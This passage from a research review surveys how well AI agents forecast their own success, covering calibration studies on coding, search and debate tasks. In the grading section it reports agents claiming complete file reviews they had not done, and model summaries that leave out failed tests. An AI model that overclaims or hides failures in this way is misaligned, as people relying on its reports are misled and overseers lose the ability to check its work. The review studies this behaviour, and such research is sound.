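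The second agent gave its forecasts at the stages described earlier. One prompt asked the forecaster whether the finished patch was correct, and another told it to look for bugs first. The table gives the average forecast at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets. Some of the averages are the sum of the success rate and the reported overconfidence.

| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
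|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished patch, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

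Every average forecast is too high except Claude's after 75% of the steps, which is 10 points too low. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts put it below 30%. A forecaster that was optimistic about every attempt would produce the same imbalance, so the AUROC is the better test of whether the forecasts distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

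For all three models, the AUROC was higher before the work than after it, even though the later forecaster had a patch to examine. The evidence for a real difference is weak. With only 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. Kaddour and colleagues find the consistency across models suggestive, but even with no real difference, all three AUROCs would be higher before the work one time in eight by chance. It is safer to conclude that the patch didn't help noticeably.

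A plausible patch may draw attention away from the difficulty of the task. For example, one task involved a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and pointed out that the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine. The forecaster that read the patch found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

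Between the 25% and 75% marks of the work, confidence fell on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. It fell by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed, and the average forecasts for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points), so stopping the attempts with the steepest falls would have stopped slightly more of the successful attempts. Gemini is a possible exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work. It had only 22 successes, though, so an interval around 0.64 would stretch from about 0.5 to nearly 0.8.

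### Telling the forecaster to look for bugs

Prompting the forecasters to look for bugs lowered every model's overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The forecasters also took more steps, 23 on average instead of 13, and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

In one case, the extra work made the forecast more accurate. A patch to OpenLibrary, an online book catalog, was supposed to add a new identifier to search results, but it failed. The ordinary forecaster had seen a sensible one-line addition and given the patch an 85% chance of success. The forecaster that was looking for bugs had followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and given the patch a 25% chance.

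The lower ECE alone does not show that this happened often, because lowering every forecast by the same amount would also have reduced the ECE. Kaddour and colleagues therefore calculated the average drop in forecasts under the bug-finding prompt separately for patches that worked and patches that failed. A larger average drop for the failed patches means that the prompt helped the forecaster distinguish them from the working ones, while equal drops mean that it only made the forecasts more pessimistic.

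GPT's forecast fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failing ones, a nearly uniform shift. Its AUROC did not improve, and the Platt scaling described earlier, which takes almost no compute, achieved far better calibration. Gemini's forecast fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Real bug-finding would produce this larger drop on failing patches, and the pattern matches the rise in both models' AUROC. But differences this large would appear by chance about 18% of the time for Gemini and 9% for Claude, so the gain in discrimination is plausible but unproven.

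Agreement between the models was also a poor sign that their forecasts were correct. Before the work, all three models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but they were correct on only 13% of those tasks, because all three usually predicted success. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct on 38% of those.

### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

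The two studies found opposite trends, even though they tested coding agents from the same companies within a few months of each other. Their set-ups differed in several ways, which may be why.

| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who forecasts | the working agent, in the same conversation | a second agent, which reads the trajectory |
| When | after every tool call | after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps |
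| Tasks | 499 from SWE-bench Verified | 100 from the harder SWE-bench Pro |
| Average forecast during the work | rose for all Claude Sonnet models, fell substantially only for GPT-4o | fell for all three models |

The timing of the forecast probably matters a good deal. The second agent in the study by Kaddour and colleagues was reading unfinished work, and at the 75% mark the patch might have been half written or might not have existed yet. When the forecaster read a finished patch, the average forecast rose from 17% to 61% for Claude, from 47% to 73% for GPT and from 67% to 77% for Gemini. This suggests that the forecaster had partly mistaken incomplete work for failing work. The comparison isn't clean, because the final forecaster read the patch but not the trajectory, so it also missed any signs of struggle along the way.

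The prompts also encouraged opposite judgments. The second agent's instructions asked it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which invites criticism. The working agent received a reminder after each call that it had calls left, and its instructions described 70 calls as more than the task needed. Its earlier forecasts also stayed in the conversation, which may have discouraged it from lowering them.

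Model family alone does not explain the difference. Claude models had the clearest rise in one study and the steepest fall in the other, although the versions were different. Harder tasks could have contributed, since SWE-bench Pro trajectories show more visible struggle. Neither study collected both kinds of forecast on the same trajectories, which would be needed to settle the question.

A third study shows that a working agent's confidence doesn't always rise. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. They used three sets of questions and five models whose weights anyone can download, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, and had the agents state their confidence at every step. Average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while the agents answered only about a third of the questions correctly. Final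 confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of each attempt for correct answers and 6 points lower for wrong ones, so it barely changed overall. Whether confidence fell therefore depends on which earlier part of the attempt it is compared with.

The agents predicted their own success poorly for most of the attempt and much better at the end. Mean AUROC was at most 0.60 at the halfway point, below 0.70 at 90%, and 0.85 at completion. Combining confidence with token probabilities did not improve the early forecasts. Li and colleagues attribute the weak early forecasts to changes of direction, since an agent's confidence in an approach it will soon abandon is a poor guide to whether its final answer will be correct. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents explicitly changed direction in 87% of attempts, with an average of 8.5 changes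 per attempt. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the steps before the last change of direction and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

Coding agents were expected to be more predictable midway, because commands change files and an early mistake stays in place. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 during the work and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end, and they changed direction less often. This fits the explanation, but it makes the SWE-bench Pro results look worse, since the AUROC there was mostly near 0.5 during the work. Coding itself can't be the cause of those low AUROCs. One difference is that the Terminal-Bench agents judged their own work in progress, while the SWE-bench Pro forecasters read records of work they had not done.

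### Judging finished work

Forecasts about finished work also vary widely in quality. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), four models gave after-the-fact forecasts. Their AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 in ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, and from 0.58 to 0.83 in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps and a failed attempt often shows no obvious errors. On SWE-bench Verified, the range was 0.70 to 0.83. Kaddour and colleagues found 0.51 to 0.58 for ordinary forecasts on SWE-bench Pro, but the results are not directly comparable, because the SWE-bench Verified patches came from a single call to the model rather than a long series of steps. SWE-bench Verified also contains many easy problems, and a forecaster can get a good AUROC just by recognizing them.

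Choosing between attempts at the same task removes that shortcut, because the difficulty is the same for all of them. Suvarna and colleagues took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each terminal task and had three models judge which was most likely to have succeeded. Each model read the log of one attempt at a time, wrote a short analysis and gave a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers took the attempt with the highest score. The log contained the agent's messages, its commands and their output, but not its private reasoning. The prompt warned the models not to trust the agent's own claims of success.

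| Who picks the attempt | Success rate on TBLite | Success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |

A perfect choice falls short of 100% because on some tasks all 32 attempts failed. All three models chose better than chance, so they can to some degree tell good attempts from bad ones even when they can't rely on task difficulty. On TBLite, the two small models closed about 30% of the gap between a random and a perfect choice, and GLM-5.2 closed 53%. GLM-5.2 did better than the small models on every pool of attempts, including its own. On its own TBLite attempts it closed 74% of the gap, which would raise its success rate from 73% to about 87%.

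The models' errors were mostly failed attempts scored as successes. Qwen3.5-9B solved the mlflow-register task only once in 32 attempts but scored 31 of them as successes, so its pick was almost random and succeeded 3% of the time. GLM-5.2 read the same logs and picked the successful attempt every time. These checks were limited because the models could not run their own tests on the result, and the researchers cut the middle out of very long logs. Suvarna and colleagues suggest letting the judge write and run tests, which would show how much of the weakness comes from being unable to do so.

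Users more often see a written summary of the work than a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports how often such summaries leave out failures. Anthropic gave the model transcripts of coding jobs that had gone partly wrong, for example because tests failed or a requested feature was missing, and asked it to summarize its work. Some of the requests praised the work first, and none asked whether anything had gone wrong. Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model overall. Anthropic cautions that the model had not produced these transcripts itself and that they are shorter than many of the real jobs where the problem occurs. The test also covers only failures visible in the transcript, so a model could report all of them and still be 85% confident in a patch with a subtle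 bug, like the one in the OpenLibrary example.

### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated whole

Asking about each step and combining the answers does not avoid these difficulties, even though a step is easier to judge than a whole task. The two-coin example given earlier shows why, and the problem gets worse with more steps. Suppose an attempt has ten steps, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and the attempt succeeds only if every step does. If the steps fail independently, the attempt succeeds 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. If the steps always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 90% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, it never succeeds, because the ten separate 10% chances of failure add up to 100%. A forecast of 90% for every step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases.

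The correct product uses a different probability for each step. Let qₖ be the probability that step k succeeds given that all the earlier steps did, and pₖ the probability that it succeeds overall. If R is the probability that all T steps succeed, then

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

holds exactly, however the steps depend on each other. The product of the pₖ is only an approximation. Lin and colleagues prove that its error is no larger than the sum of the gaps between the two kinds of probability:

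|R − p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃| + … + |q_T − p_T|

Each gap depends on three quantities:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that every step before step k succeeds, and ρₖ is the correlation between the success of step k and an error-free run before it. In the example where all the failures coincide, ρₖ is 1, the first square root is 0.3 and the second is one third, so each gap is 0.1. The nine gaps add up to a bound of 0.9, which holds but is loose, since the true error is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55.

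Long tasks are difficult because of the last factor, which grows from 0.33 when the chance of an error-free run up to step k is 90% to 1.36 when that chance has dropped to 35%. The same correlation then produces a gap four times as wide. In a typical 20-step case from Lin and colleagues, the bound exceeds 1, and so becomes useless, once the correlations reach about 0.13.

The effect was measured on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where a built-in planner shows after each action whether the agent has moved further from its goal. Qwen3.5-9B attempted 134 different games several times each, with up to 50 steps per attempt. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gave a 49% chance of getting through 20 steps without a wrong move. The actual figure was 62%, which is 13 points higher and well within the 23-point bound. An underestimate is expected when a good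 step makes the next good step more likely.

Agents misjudge the success rate of each step, though, and these errors compound. An agent that states 95% for each of ten independent steps with a true rate of 90% would forecast 60% for the whole task, when the true rate is 35%. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four questions and multiplied its confidence in each answer to get a forecast for the chain. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains. Where they could separate the causes, overconfidence about single answers accounted for about 47 points of the error and dependence between answers for about 5, so better forecasts of each step would have helped much more than a better way of combining them.

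Agents sometimes repair a failed step, as noted earlier, but this rarely saved the attempt in the ALFWorld experiment. Qwen3.5-9B made its first wrong move about a third of the way through an attempt, on average, and was 86% confident in that move. In about 60% of these attempts it later recovered, meaning the planner's remaining route to the goal became as short as it had been before the error, but only 10% of them succeeded. The agent usually seems to have spent too many steps on the detour and run out.

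### What the number of steps reveals

If agents run out of steps, counting steps should help predict failure. Lin and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts success from the current step number alone and compared it with the success forecasts that agents gave at every step. They ran the comparison on ALFWorld and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one encyclopedia article.

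| Task and model | AUROC, stated forecast | AUROC, step number | Brier score, stated forecast | Brier score, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

On HotpotQA, the differences are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Most attempts there lasted only three steps, so the step number gave little information. On ALFWorld, the formula based on step number clearly beat the agents' forecasts on both measures. This comparison slightly favors the formula, because the researchers fitted it to known outcomes and the agents had no such help. Recalibrating the agents' forecasts on known outcomes removed nearly all of the calibration error but left the AUROC at about 0.5.

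These AUROCs pool the forecasts from all the steps. The step number predicts success well in this pool because successful attempts tend to end earlier than failed ones, but it cannot separate attempts compared at the same step. On ALFWorld, the easiest type of game took an average of 16 steps and ended in success 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. Agents could use the step number in their forecasts, since an attempt that has reached step 45 of 50 is probably failing.

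The agents barely took this into account. At each stage, Lin and colleagues compared the average forecast with the share of attempts still running that went on to succeed. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 points too low over the first ten steps of an ALFWorld attempt and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B's were 30 points too high at the start and 83 points too high at the end. Llama's forecasts therefore rose from around 60% to at least 83% as its chances of success fell. That would also explain its AUROC of 0.29, since its highest forecasts came late, in attempts that mostly failed. Qwen's forecasts may not have risen much. They averaged about 40% early on, and an agent that keeps forecasting 40% becomes badly overconfident once most of the successful attempts have ended.

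An average over the whole run can hide this pattern. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, but pooling all the steps gave an ECE of only 0.125. A single recalibration map reduced the ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, because it adjusts a 70% forecast the same way at every step.

Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident in its individual actions on ALFWorld, by 23 points over the first ten steps and 31 points over the last ten. Near the end of an attempt, it underrated its next action but greatly overrated its chance of finishing the task.

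Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026 to see whether a stronger model would do better. It answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-32B, and its forecasts ranked the attempts better than the step number did. But its calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.25. Its forecasts were too high at every step, by about 25 points early on and 61 points late. The late figure is based on only 13 forecasts because the model usually finished in two or three steps.

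## Why do agents expect to succeed too often?

Models' forecasts of their own success were too high in almost every test so far, across several companies' models and at every stage of the work. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true. Much of the evidence comes from models that answer questions and take no actions, so it is not always clear how much applies to agents.

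### Forecasts respond too weakly to difficulty

If a model's forecasts of success barely change with task difficulty, they will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. Psychologists documented this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance.

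Their new test, LifeEval, gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within a stated margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the true probability that each guess is right, so the researchers could compare forecasts with those probabilities instead of single outcomes. The margin in each question also indicates to the model how hard the question is.

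With a margin of one year, the models' average forecast was 34% and the true probability was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. The true probability therefore rose by 82 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while the forecasts rose by only 46. A straight line through the two results is

forecast = 0.29 + 0.56 × true probability

On this line, forecasts are too high when the true probability is below about 66% and too low when it is above.

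Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern to noise. Difficulty lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only to the extent that the model detects it. If that is right, a model can look overconfident without being generally optimistic, because researchers test it on tasks it often fails, such as the SWE-bench Pro repairs.

The same models should then underrate themselves on easy tasks, and they do underrate themselves on easy questions. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 98% of a set of reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test, but its average confidence was 76%. By contrast, GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, with an average confidence of 86%.

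Agents fit this explanation less well. GLM-5.2 completed 73% of the TBLite terminal tasks, so the line above would put its average forecast about 3 points too low, but the actual average was 13 points too high. The line comes from very different questions, so this is only a hint that agents have some optimism beyond what the line accounts for. The forecasts in those terminal tests also followed the task set's difficulty more closely than the model's ability, so agents may misjudge themselves more than they misjudge the task.

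Agents probably also had information about difficulty that they did not use. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites a statistical model by Ge and colleagues that predicts success on SWE-bench Verified problems from features of the task alone. Its AUROC on new problems was 0.84, or 0.79 when it used only the problem's description. The in-advance forecasts Kaddour and colleagues collected separated successes from failures much less well, though on a different and harder set. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts were so close to 100% that they could hardly vary with difficulty.

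The hard-easy effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models in the LifeEval study. Their overconfidence rose by 0.17 points for each extra point of difficulty, compared with 0.73 for the other six models. Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables, since an automated check found strong signs of memorization in 71% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs, and its overconfidence rose at a similar rate of 0.18.

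### Models may favor their own work

A model might also overrate a solution because it wrote that solution itself. Earlier studies found that language models tend to prefer their own text. To test whether this explains the overconfidence, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge their own and each other's finished patches, with a sample of only 25. The table gives the average forecasts.

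| Forecaster | GPT-5.2-Codex's patches | Gemini 3 Pro's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

Kaddour and colleagues attribute the 23-point gap in GPT's forecasts to self-preference and note that Gemini showed the opposite. A simpler explanation is that both models rated GPT's patches higher because they were better. GPT also had the higher success rate on the full set of 100 tasks. If patch quality affected both forecasters equally, it accounts for 21 points of the gap and self-preference for about 2, which is far too small to detect with this sample.

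Whichever reading is right, overconfidence remained in all four combinations, and the highest average was for another model's work, so giving the patches to a different model would not have solved the problem.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) found a clearer bias toward a model's own side. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, held 60 three-round debates on policy questions. After each speech, the model privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so accurate forecasts must average 50%. This made it possible to measure the bias without knowing who had won, which was useful because the AI judges often disagreed.

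On average, the models put their chance of winning at 73% after the opening speeches, which each side wrote before seeing anything from the other. The average rose to 78% after the rebuttals and 83% after the closing speeches. By then, each model had read all of its opponent's speeches except the last. In 62% of the debates, both sides put their chance of winning at 75% or more.

A model might expect to win because it assumes its opponent is weaker, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves and told them their opponent was equally capable. The average forecast of winning was still 64% at the start and 75% at the end. When the instructions stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50% to 57%.

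The rise suggests that the models gave their own arguments more weight than the replies. Prompting them to also consider why the opponent could win cut the increase to 3 points, much as the bug-finding prompt lowered coding agents' forecasts. However, the debaters were told to argue for one side, and coding agents are not. Human college debaters in an earlier study put their chances of winning at 65% on average, so arguing for a side may inflate anyone's forecast.

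### Search results and error messages

Tool output may also affect an agent's confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a search tool, which returns text that may or may not be relevant, with a Python interpreter, which runs code and reports errors. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups: answering without a tool, using the tool because the prompt told it to, and using the tool after reinforcement learning. The search tool was for factual questions from NQ and HotpotQA, and the interpreter for mathematics problems from the AIME competition and MATH-500.

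The table gives the model's average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Python | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

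Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with Python. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something. An agent may then treat the presence of results as support for its answer.

The measure leaves out right answers, though, and search produced many more of them. On NQ, accuracy rose from 15.5% without a tool to 43.1% after training. If the model without a tool was 88% confident in all its wrong answers, its average confidence was at least 74% (0.845 × 88%), which is 59 points above its accuracy. The trained search agent's ECE was 53 points, and overconfidence can't exceed ECE. So training with search probably reduced overconfidence on NQ, even though it made the model more confident in its wrong answers.

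The comparison also doesn't distinguish the effect of the tool from the effect of the question type, because the model used search for factual questions and Python for mathematics. Giving it both tools on the same questions would separate the two. Python had a modest effect, since the trained agent was still 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers.

Coding agents run code constantly, so this explanation predicts that they will be less overconfident than search agents, and perhaps become less overconfident as they work. But the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more overconfident as they worked. A command that runs without an error may reassure an agent much as a page of search results does, even if the repair is wrong.

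Xuan and colleagues also trained agents with a reward for both accurate confidence and right answers, which cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 68% while keeping accuracy competitive.

### Grading that scores only right or wrong

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors partly to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and none by declining, so guessing scores better however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, including SWE-bench, score answers this way. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, which favors models that guess.

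A penalty for wrong answers would change this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the instructions state openly. Guessing then earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model gains by answering only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

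*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the argument, with an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini, although it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

The argument applies well to an agent's decision to submit its work. On SWE-bench, an agent scores zero whether it reports that it could not fix the bug or submits a broken patch. Submitting a patch can therefore only help its score, although most users would prefer an honest report of failure.

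Some agents present unfinished work as finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents built on 12 models by asking them to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, or about 55% of all runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. These results fit the argument about grading, but the experiment did not show that training caused the behavior, and it measured reports of work already done rather than forecasts.

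Right-or-wrong grading explains why ordinary training does not correct an inflated forecast, but not why the forecast is inflated to begin with. An agent could submit every patch and accurately forecast a 30% chance of success each time without lowering its SWE-bench score. Training on test results even gives an agent some incentive to assess its work accurately, because an agent that can recognize a broken patch can repair it.

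Perhaps training on such grades makes a model's writing sound more certain, and its stated confidence rises to match. In OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which is consistent with an effect of training. But in the experiments with tools, reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised the search agent's confidence in wrong answers and lowered the Python agent's.

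### The stated number may not be the model's best estimate

A model's internal activity might contain a better estimate of its chance of success than the number it states. If so, a probe, the small classifier described earlier, should separate the model's successes from its failures better than the stated numbers do. The model's choices should also follow the internal estimate when the two disagree. Better calibration alone would be weak evidence that the model has such an estimate, because researchers train the probe on known outcomes, and adjusting the stated numbers to fit known outcomes would improve their calibration too.

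Probes have generally done better than stated confidence on questions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which used questions about future events, answers with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) had both a higher AUROC and a lower ECE than stated confidence, so it did more than rescale the stated numbers. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes beat stated confidence in all three subject areas, although the gain in mathematics was modest.

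The internal estimate is not always good, though. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found internal activity that accounted for much of both the model's stated confidence and a confidence score based on token probabilities. This activity predicted whether answers were right with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the token-based score, so even a model that reported its internal signal perfectly would have forecast poorly.

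There is also evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects something the model uses. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence and later decided whether to commit to the answer. The stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In the debates, a model's private reasoning sometimes also contained a number. In debates between different models, that number differed from the stated forecast only 9% of the time.

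Stated confidence may measure how plausible the work looks. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) concludes that, for the models and task it tested, stated confidence worked as a yes-or-no check on the answer and did not track problems in the reasoning. This would fit the coding agents that gave high forecasts to sensible-looking patches that failed. Stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use a single prompt.

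There is less evidence for agents. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested three small coding models on tasks in Python, a command shell and a database language. A probe that read the model's internal activity at each action had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities. But they did not compare the probe with stated forecasts. They also recorded only one attempt per task, so the probe may just have learned which tasks were hard.

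Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether probes could distinguish successes from failures on the same task, using data from two models that had attempted each of 500 tasks ten times. The probes barely separated the two early in an attempt but became more accurate later. A predictor that used only each task's known failure rate reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 when the researchers pooled attempts at different tasks. At the start of an attempt, then, a model's internal activity may contain little information about how that attempt will go. If so, an agent could not give a better forecast even if its stated confidence matched that activity exactly.

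### What researchers have tested on agents

Self-preference is the only explanation that has been tested directly on coding agents' own patches, and that test was small. The terminal and software tests provide some evidence about the hard-easy effect, but nobody has varied the difficulty of agents' tasks as precisely as LifeEval does. The comparison of search with Python was done with agents, but they used a three-billion-parameter model and answered short questions.

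The work on right-or-wrong grading combines a mathematical argument with tests on factual questions. No experiment has changed how agents are graded during training to see whether their forecasts of success fall. The comparisons of probes with models' stated confidence all come from question answering. To extend them to agents, researchers would need to collect stated forecasts and internal activity from the same attempts, with many attempts per task.

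## Does reasoning training make agents better at predicting their own success?

In the LifeEval test, reasoning models' stated confidence followed question difficulty much more closely than other models' did. Reasoning training rewards a model for correct answers reached after long written reasoning. A model that learns to check its work and try other approaches might also learn to notice when it is likely to fail.

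Reasoning models are usually better than models without reasoning training at judging their finished answers, at least on questions they can work out by thinking. There is much less evidence on whether reasoning training helps agents forecast their success when much or all of the work remains, and it shows no clear advantage.

### Success rates and apparent self-knowledge

Reasoning training makes models better at many tasks, and a higher success rate reduces overconfidence even in a model that has learned nothing about itself. The table shows how an agent that forecasts 95% for every task would score at two base rates of success.

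| Measure | Base rate 35% | Base rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 60 points | 5 points |
| ECE | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Brier score from always stating the base rate | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent can't tell one task from another in either column, yet its overconfidence, ECE and Brier score all look far better in the second. AUROC, resolution and a comparison of its Brier score with that of always stating the base rate show the lack of skill at both rates. Resolution cannot exceed b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. This maximum is 0.23 at a base rate of 35% and 0.09 at 90%, so a fair comparison of two models uses the share of the maximum that each one reaches.

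Even AUROC depends partly on ability. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends heavily on how good the subject is at the task. Psychologists measure that ability with d′ (d-prime), and therefore also calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Because the two share units, a meta-d′ well below d′ suggests that the ratings carry less information than the subject's performance would allow. But d′ suits tasks such as telling a signal from noise, and software repair has no obvious equivalent, so for agents it is probably simpler to compare models that have similar success rates on the same tasks.

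### Judging an answer after reasoning

The most favorable results come from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared six reasoning models with the ordinary models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. Every model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, tested factual knowledge, and the other four came from the hard multiple-choice tests SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The models reasoned about the question, then about their confidence, and then chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

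The reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. In the other three, they had a lower AUROC but still a better Brier score. The count may be slightly off, because the main tables list identical results in all 16 columns for QwQ and for Qwen3 with reasoning turned on, which looks like a copying error.

The factual questions make the most useful comparison because reasoning barely changes accuracy on them. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, answered 57% of the NonambigQA questions correctly, compared with 64% for its ordinary counterpart, GLM-4. But its ECE was lower (0.21 against 0.25) and its AUROC was higher (0.72 against 0.64), so the gain did not come from a higher success rate. Other models gained less in AUROC. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's AUROC was only 0.01 higher than its ordinary counterpart's on TriviaQA and 0.03 higher on NonambigQA.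 Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.13 to 0.04, but recalibration could have achieved much of that reduction without reasoning training.

To find out where the gains came from, Yoon and colleagues edited the written reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model state its confidence again. Cutting the passages where it explored alternatives or backtracked raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.04 to 0.16 and lowered its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.73, but did not change its accuracy. Cutting the passage where it reasoned about its own confidence made much less difference.

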